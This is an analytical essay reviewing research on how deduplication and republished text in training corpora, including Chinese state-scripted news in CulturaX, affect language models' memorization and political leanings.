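The Pythia models allow an unusually direct test of whether deduplication changes a model's politics. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, and eight more with the same designs on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed using MinHash. They released all the models, the training data and 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training.

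The developers set the similarity threshold at 0.87. If they used five-word shingles, a 600-word report with up to about 89 words added at the end would count as a duplicate of the plain version, but one with more added text would not. Deduplication should therefore have removed many short editor's notes from the second corpus, except where the copy it kept was the one with the note.

Two other differences between the sets of models complicate the comparison. Deduplication shrank the corpus from about 300 billion to 207 billion tokens, but both sets were trained on 300 billion, so the models with the smaller corpus were trained on about half of it twice. Researchers can avoid this problem by using versions saved before the second pass began. The Pile's makers had also deliberately repeated some of its sources, so removing duplicates changes the balance between those sources as well as the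 number of news copies. A political difference between the two sets of models could come from either change.

No one appears to have published a political comparison of the two sets. The closest work, *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024), tests for gender bias. It uses sentence pairs that differ only in whether the pronoun is masculine or feminine and contain no other words strongly associated with either gender. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it made neither sentence more than 1.65 times as likely as the other.

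Deduplication had no consistent effect across the seven model sizes compared. On the shortest sentences, three deduplicated models were neutral more often than the originals and four less often, with differences from +6.7 to −17.1 percentage points. The original 12-billion-parameter model favoured the feminine version more often than the masculine one by 21 percentage points, and the deduplicated model did so by 49. Because each size was trained only once on each corpus, it isn't possible to tell how much of these differences comes from deduplication and how much from chance variation between runs, and a political comparison would have the same weakness.

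In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of the training data, repeated that part of the training, and found less gender bias on one benchmark. A researcher could similarly remove partisan notes from the last part of the data, keep the articles, and repeat that part of the training. This would be more precise than comparing the two existing sets because it would leave the mix of sources almost unchanged.

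### Whether questionnaires measure political views

These comparisons all depend on a reliable measure of a model's politics, and researchers disagree about whether questionnaires provide one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge an objection from Röttger and colleagues, who found that models can give different answers when they respond freely than when they choose from a fixed list. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot don't ask it to choose from a list. Feng and colleagues also list complaints that the Political Compass has vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian bias.

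Base models are especially hard to test in this way because they often don't answer the question. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports no average political skew in their answers, but Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as its later versions. Inconsistent answers tend to cancel out, so a score near the centre could mean that a base model has no lean or that the test missed one.

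There is better evidence that political leanings are stable in finished chatbots. *PoliticsBench* (2026) describes a test of eight models in 20 role-play scenarios with four stages each, scored from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, was slightly to the right, but not significantly so. No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages. This is good evidence that the scores don't drift during a conversation, but a different kind of test could produce different scores.

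Other methods don't ask models for their opinions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes having models write policy recommendations and comparing the vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. The score is the text's distance from one party's language minus its distance from the other's, so it can reveal a political lean in a model that never states an opinion. A model trained on articles with altered terms, like those on the Fox website, might shift on this measure without changing any of its questionnaire answers.

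Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one random tweet from each party, the direction ranks the two correctly about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the direction while the model was writing shifted its output. The model clearly represents partisanship, but it would need to do so to predict tweets from either party. The direction alone therefore doesn't show which side the model takes by default.

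The results also depend on the subject and language of the questions. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested models in two languages on issues related to the United States and China, and concluded that researchers need to measure bias separately for each language and context. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's origin was the better predictor of its bias.

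## A case traced from newspaper to model: scripted news in China

Researchers have traced republished political text from newspapers to a training corpus, and then to the answers of commercial chatbots, in only one case. The text is news that the Chinese government writes and orders newspapers to print. The slant is in the original article rather than added by a republisher, so the case doesn't directly test the effect of partisan notes.

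### How to tell a script from a syndicated article

In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied what they call scripted propaganda, the "coerced reprinting of lightly adapted government-authored articles". The scripts come from state media such as Xinhua, the national news agency. Newspapers can also run Xinhua reports by choice, so the researchers needed a way to tell coerced reprints from voluntary ones.

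The researchers looked for similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Weather reports and football news, which papers share voluntarily, rarely formed such large groups. They then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

The method depends on those directives. Ten of 46 American newspapers could easily run the same AP report on the same day without being told to, and the rule would wrongly count it as a script.

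Between 2012 and 2022, scripts rose from 6.1% to 7.8% of the articles in Communist Party newspapers. In commercial papers they rose from 2% to 4%, although SCCEI also gives the figures as 4% and 6%. Scripts were much more common in prominent places, and their share of the front pages of Party papers rose from about 5% to about 20%. The share also varied by subject, from 40.6% of articles on diplomacy to 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. Some scripts, such as a 2012 report on heavy rain, looked like plain news.

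Newspapers also changed the scripts less and less over the decade, which should make the copies easier for deduplication to remove, at least when a web page contains little besides the script.

### Searching a training corpus for the scripts

A second team, with some of the same members, looked for this text in training data. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined 530,694 scripted newspaper articles with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media". After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, about 622,000 articles remained.

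The project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes a search of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. Its 189.5 million Chinese documents come from five earlier collections of web text. Software split each text into words, because written Chinese has no spaces between them, and then grouped the words into five-word sequences called shingles. A document counted as a match if the cosine similarity between its shingles and those of any state-coordinated article was at least 0.2.

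That threshold is much lower than the 0.85 or 0.90 of the American newsroom studies because those studies compared single words instead of five-word runs. Two unrelated articles on one subject share many single words but few five-word runs. Two research assistants also checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

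The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents with political keywords, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for those that mentioned plenums of the Party's Central Committee. Documents that mentioned football or the weather had rates close to the overall figure.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64%, the share of documents matching state-coordinated text, is about 41 times the share from the Chinese Wikipedia site. This isn't a fair comparison, because the first share is based on copied passages and the second on web addresses. When they searched for Wikipedia passages in the same way, they found matches in 0.13% of documents, so the state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

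Only 12.2% of the matches came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. A developer who blocked every site on the researchers' list would keep almost nine tenths of the matches. The true share from government and news sites is probably higher, since the list was incomplete. Even so, the ten sites with the most matches supplied only about 21,400 documents, less than 1% of the total. Those ten included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

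A match is often not a republished article. When the assistants compared the topics of the two texts in each pair, they most often answered that there was no central focus, usually because the CulturaX page combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than compulsory reprinting does. The count of 3.1 million documents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of republished scripts in the corpus, and the true number could be much lower.

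### Why deduplication left these pages in the corpus

CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates from the corpus. Waight and colleagues do not describe the method, but they warn that a page from one site may be missing because the corpus has a copy from another. This suggests that the developers compared whole documents, which would not have removed most of the pages that the search found.

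Suppose a script and a web page each have 600 words, and therefore 596 shingles, none of them repeated. If they share s shingles, their cosine similarity is

s / 596.

They reach 0.2 when they share 120 shingles, which could be a single passage of 124 words. Their Jaccard similarity is then only 0.11. FineWeb's MinHash settings give two such documents about a one in three million chance of matching.

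A composite page can even contain the whole script. If the page has M shingles, including all 596 from the script, the cosine similarity is

√(596 / M).

This value stays at or above 0.2 until the page is about 25 times as long as the script. At that length the Jaccard similarity is 0.04, so MinHash would almost certainly not match the page to the script.

Substring deduplication would have removed the copied passages, since 124 words is well above the usual threshold of 50 tokens. The large number of surviving passages suggests that the developers did not use this method, or used it on only part of the corpus.

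### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models could complete phrases from the scripts. They selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and a similar number typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase. A phrase counted as memorized if turning the model's ending into the real one took fewer than four edits for every ten characters.

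The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases. When the limit was two edits for every ten characters, about half as many phrases counted as memorized.

To check whether official slogans are simply easy to guess, the researchers looked up the first half of each phrase in about 9.5 million CulturaX documents and recorded how it continued. Only 6.47% of the state-coordinated openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The state-coordinated phrases should therefore have been harder to guess, which makes memorization a better explanation.

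Many of the ordinary phrases were predictable because they came from standard notices on republished articles. The paper's supplement lists a random selection of memorized phrases, and five of the six ordinary ones are from notices about reprinting or authorship. In one, the portal Sina.com states that it published an article to spread information and that this "does not imply endorsement of its views". Another is an instruction to other sites to keep the credit for the source. The models completed three of these five phrases without error.

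This is good evidence that commercial models memorize text that republishers add to articles. The notices are neutral, so they don't count as added framing. But a model could probably memorize an equally common partisan slogan just as easily.

In the 9.5 million documents, the median state-coordinated opening occurred 89 times, compared with 3,469 for the median ordinary one. Repetition usually makes text easier to memorize, yet the models did at least as well on the rarer state-coordinated phrases. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic remove many repeated notices before training but leave phrases that are part of an article's text.

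A model could have learned a short official phrase from a speech or a government document instead of a news article. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They took three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half of the passage. At least one model completed the passage in 37 cases, or about 0.6%. Claude Opus completed 26, the most of any model.

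Even these longer passages may not come from a single article. Four of the models completed the message of condolence Xi sent after a passenger plane caught fire at a Moscow airport. Some of them also completed his message after the explosion in Beirut, which has almost the same sentences. A model could have learned the formula from many such messages and filled in the details from the prompt.

### Training a model on scripted news

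Memorization doesn't show that the scripts changed the models' political slant. To test whether they did, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta, on Chinese text. The model's original training data included very little Chinese, so it probably contained few scripts, if any.

They trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of documents:

- scripted news from Chinese newspapers
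- other news from the same state-controlled papers, matched to the scripts by topic, year and length
- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, without pages that resembled state-coordinated articles

They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the first saved version had trained on no more than about 3.3 million tokens of Chinese. They then trained every saved version to follow instructions, using the same 6,706 examples, nearly all in English.

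The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the instruction training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answers were chosen close to 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The answers to one question after 64,000 examples show how large the differences could be.

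| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
| --- | --- |
| None | Yes, with power in the hands of the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |
| Other state-controlled news | No, China has a hybrid system |
| Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |

The contrast is less clear on a question about local elections. All four models called the elections fair and just, at least to some extent, and the model trained on web pages added that China has a multi-party system.

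The training also affected answers in other languages. The project's page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports the largest effects for traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and a smaller effect for English. The main results were similar with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Instruction training in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect. This fits the experiment on company preferences, in which later training removed most of the planted text's effect. Commercial developers train chatbots on far more than 6,706 instructions, in many languages, so the effect on a finished product could be much smaller.

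The scripts were also the last Chinese text the model trained on, and models tend to retain text from late in training better. For this reason, Waight and colleagues say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism and doesn't reproduce how companies train their models.

### Wording or repetition?

The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most useful part of the experiment, because both sets come from the same papers. But scripts differ from the other news in that the government writes them and many newspapers print them. If the training set contained several copies of each script, repetition could explain part of the result.

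According to the supplement, the researchers deduplicated both sets, but its figures show that many near-copies remained. Of the 41,517 scripted articles in the set, 6,499 were articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed, and these belonged to only 1,788 clusters, an average of 3.6 versions of each script.

This is roughly what we would expect if deduplication removed very few copies. The researchers drew the training articles from a random sample of about 1 million out of some 10 million. If 30 to 46 newspapers print a script, a one-in-ten sample contains about 3 to 4.6 copies of it. Deduplication may therefore have removed only exact copies.

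The other state-controlled articles had not appeared in such large groups, so they probably contained much less repetition. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the government's wording from the effect of repeating it.

If the articles were in random order, repetition of whole scripts probably doesn't explain the early jump, because few scripts would appear more than once in the first 6,400 examples. According to the supplement, the two sets of news followed the same sequence of topics, lengths and years, but copies of one script could still have been close together. Official phrases also recur across different scripts, and removing duplicate articles wouldn't change that.

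The topic matching was also rough because it used broad categories such as local politics. A script that praised Xi could have been paired with an article on a routine local meeting, so the more favourable answers might come from what the scripts were about as well as how they described it.

Which explanation is right may not matter much for China, because the government controls the wording and orders the repetition. It matters more for English-language news, where a partisan editor's note may appear on only one page. If the scripts' effect depends on repetition, such notes would have much less influence than one would expect from the 80% win rate.

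### Answers in Chinese and in English

If Chinese state media influence commercial chatbots, the chatbots should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about other countries.

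The researchers repeated the comparison with more models, a different set of questions and an AI judge.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Real questions from Chinese users about Xi or the Communist Party produced the same pattern. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, but on the project's website Waight and colleagues have repeated several of the tests with newer models.

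The difference between languages has several possible causes besides scripts. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China of their own accord, and censors remove criticism that would otherwise be in the training data. A developer's later training may also work differently in Chinese. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their studies have other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains all the results together. That seems reasonable for state control of the media as a whole, but it is less convincing for scripts in particular, because censorship alone could produce the same difference between languages.

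The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or those in English were slightly more favourable.

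The researchers tested several rival explanations:

- The English answers might favour free countries. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese.
- Models might be more positive about everything in some languages. But questions about the United States and China generally did not show the same pattern.
- The press freedom index might be misleading. Other measures of censorship and media freedom led to the same conclusion.

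The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which often avoid judging political figures. The study also can't rule out that press freedom is correlated with something else that affects a country's web text, such as how much its citizens criticise the government online.

### What carries over to English-language news

The findings about partial copies and memorized notices should apply in any language. Copied passages can spread far beyond the sites that first published them, so a list of partisan news sites would miss many copies.

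Deduplication reduces the weight of the Chinese government's version of events in the training data, because every copy of a script repeats it. But when partisan sites add notes to an AP report, the repeated text is the neutral part, so removing copies can give the partisan notes more weight.

Copying was also far more common in the Chinese newspapers, where scripts made up about 5% of articles. In the 2018 newsroom data, copies of mainstream American articles on right-wing sites other than the Drudge Report made up about 0.06% of the collection. The Chinese scripts promote a single government's views, while American republishers add notes for and against the same policies. A network such as CopyCop is a closer parallel because one operator can repeat the same message on hundreds of sites, but that operator can't order established newspapers to print it.

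An American or British republisher also cannot remove competing accounts, and most English-language stories have many. By contrast, before the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020, the Chinese newspapers in the SCCEI summary published fewer than 50 articles a day about COVID-19, and nearly all were scripted. A model trained on those articles would have had little unscripted coverage to learn from.

When most speakers of a language live in one country, that country's institutions have more influence over the language's training text. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Waight and colleagues found a similar effect with childhood vaccination schedules, where health ministries publish much of the official text. Among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, models were more likely to give the correct national schedule if most speakers of the country's language lived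 there. English has speakers and publishers in many countries, so no single group of republishers has comparable control over English training text.

The researchers' main test of commercial models wouldn't work for republished news with added partisan text either. They could compare answers in Chinese with answers in English because the scripts are mostly in Chinese. An AP report and the partisan note above it are both in English, so changing the language of the question would not separate their effects.
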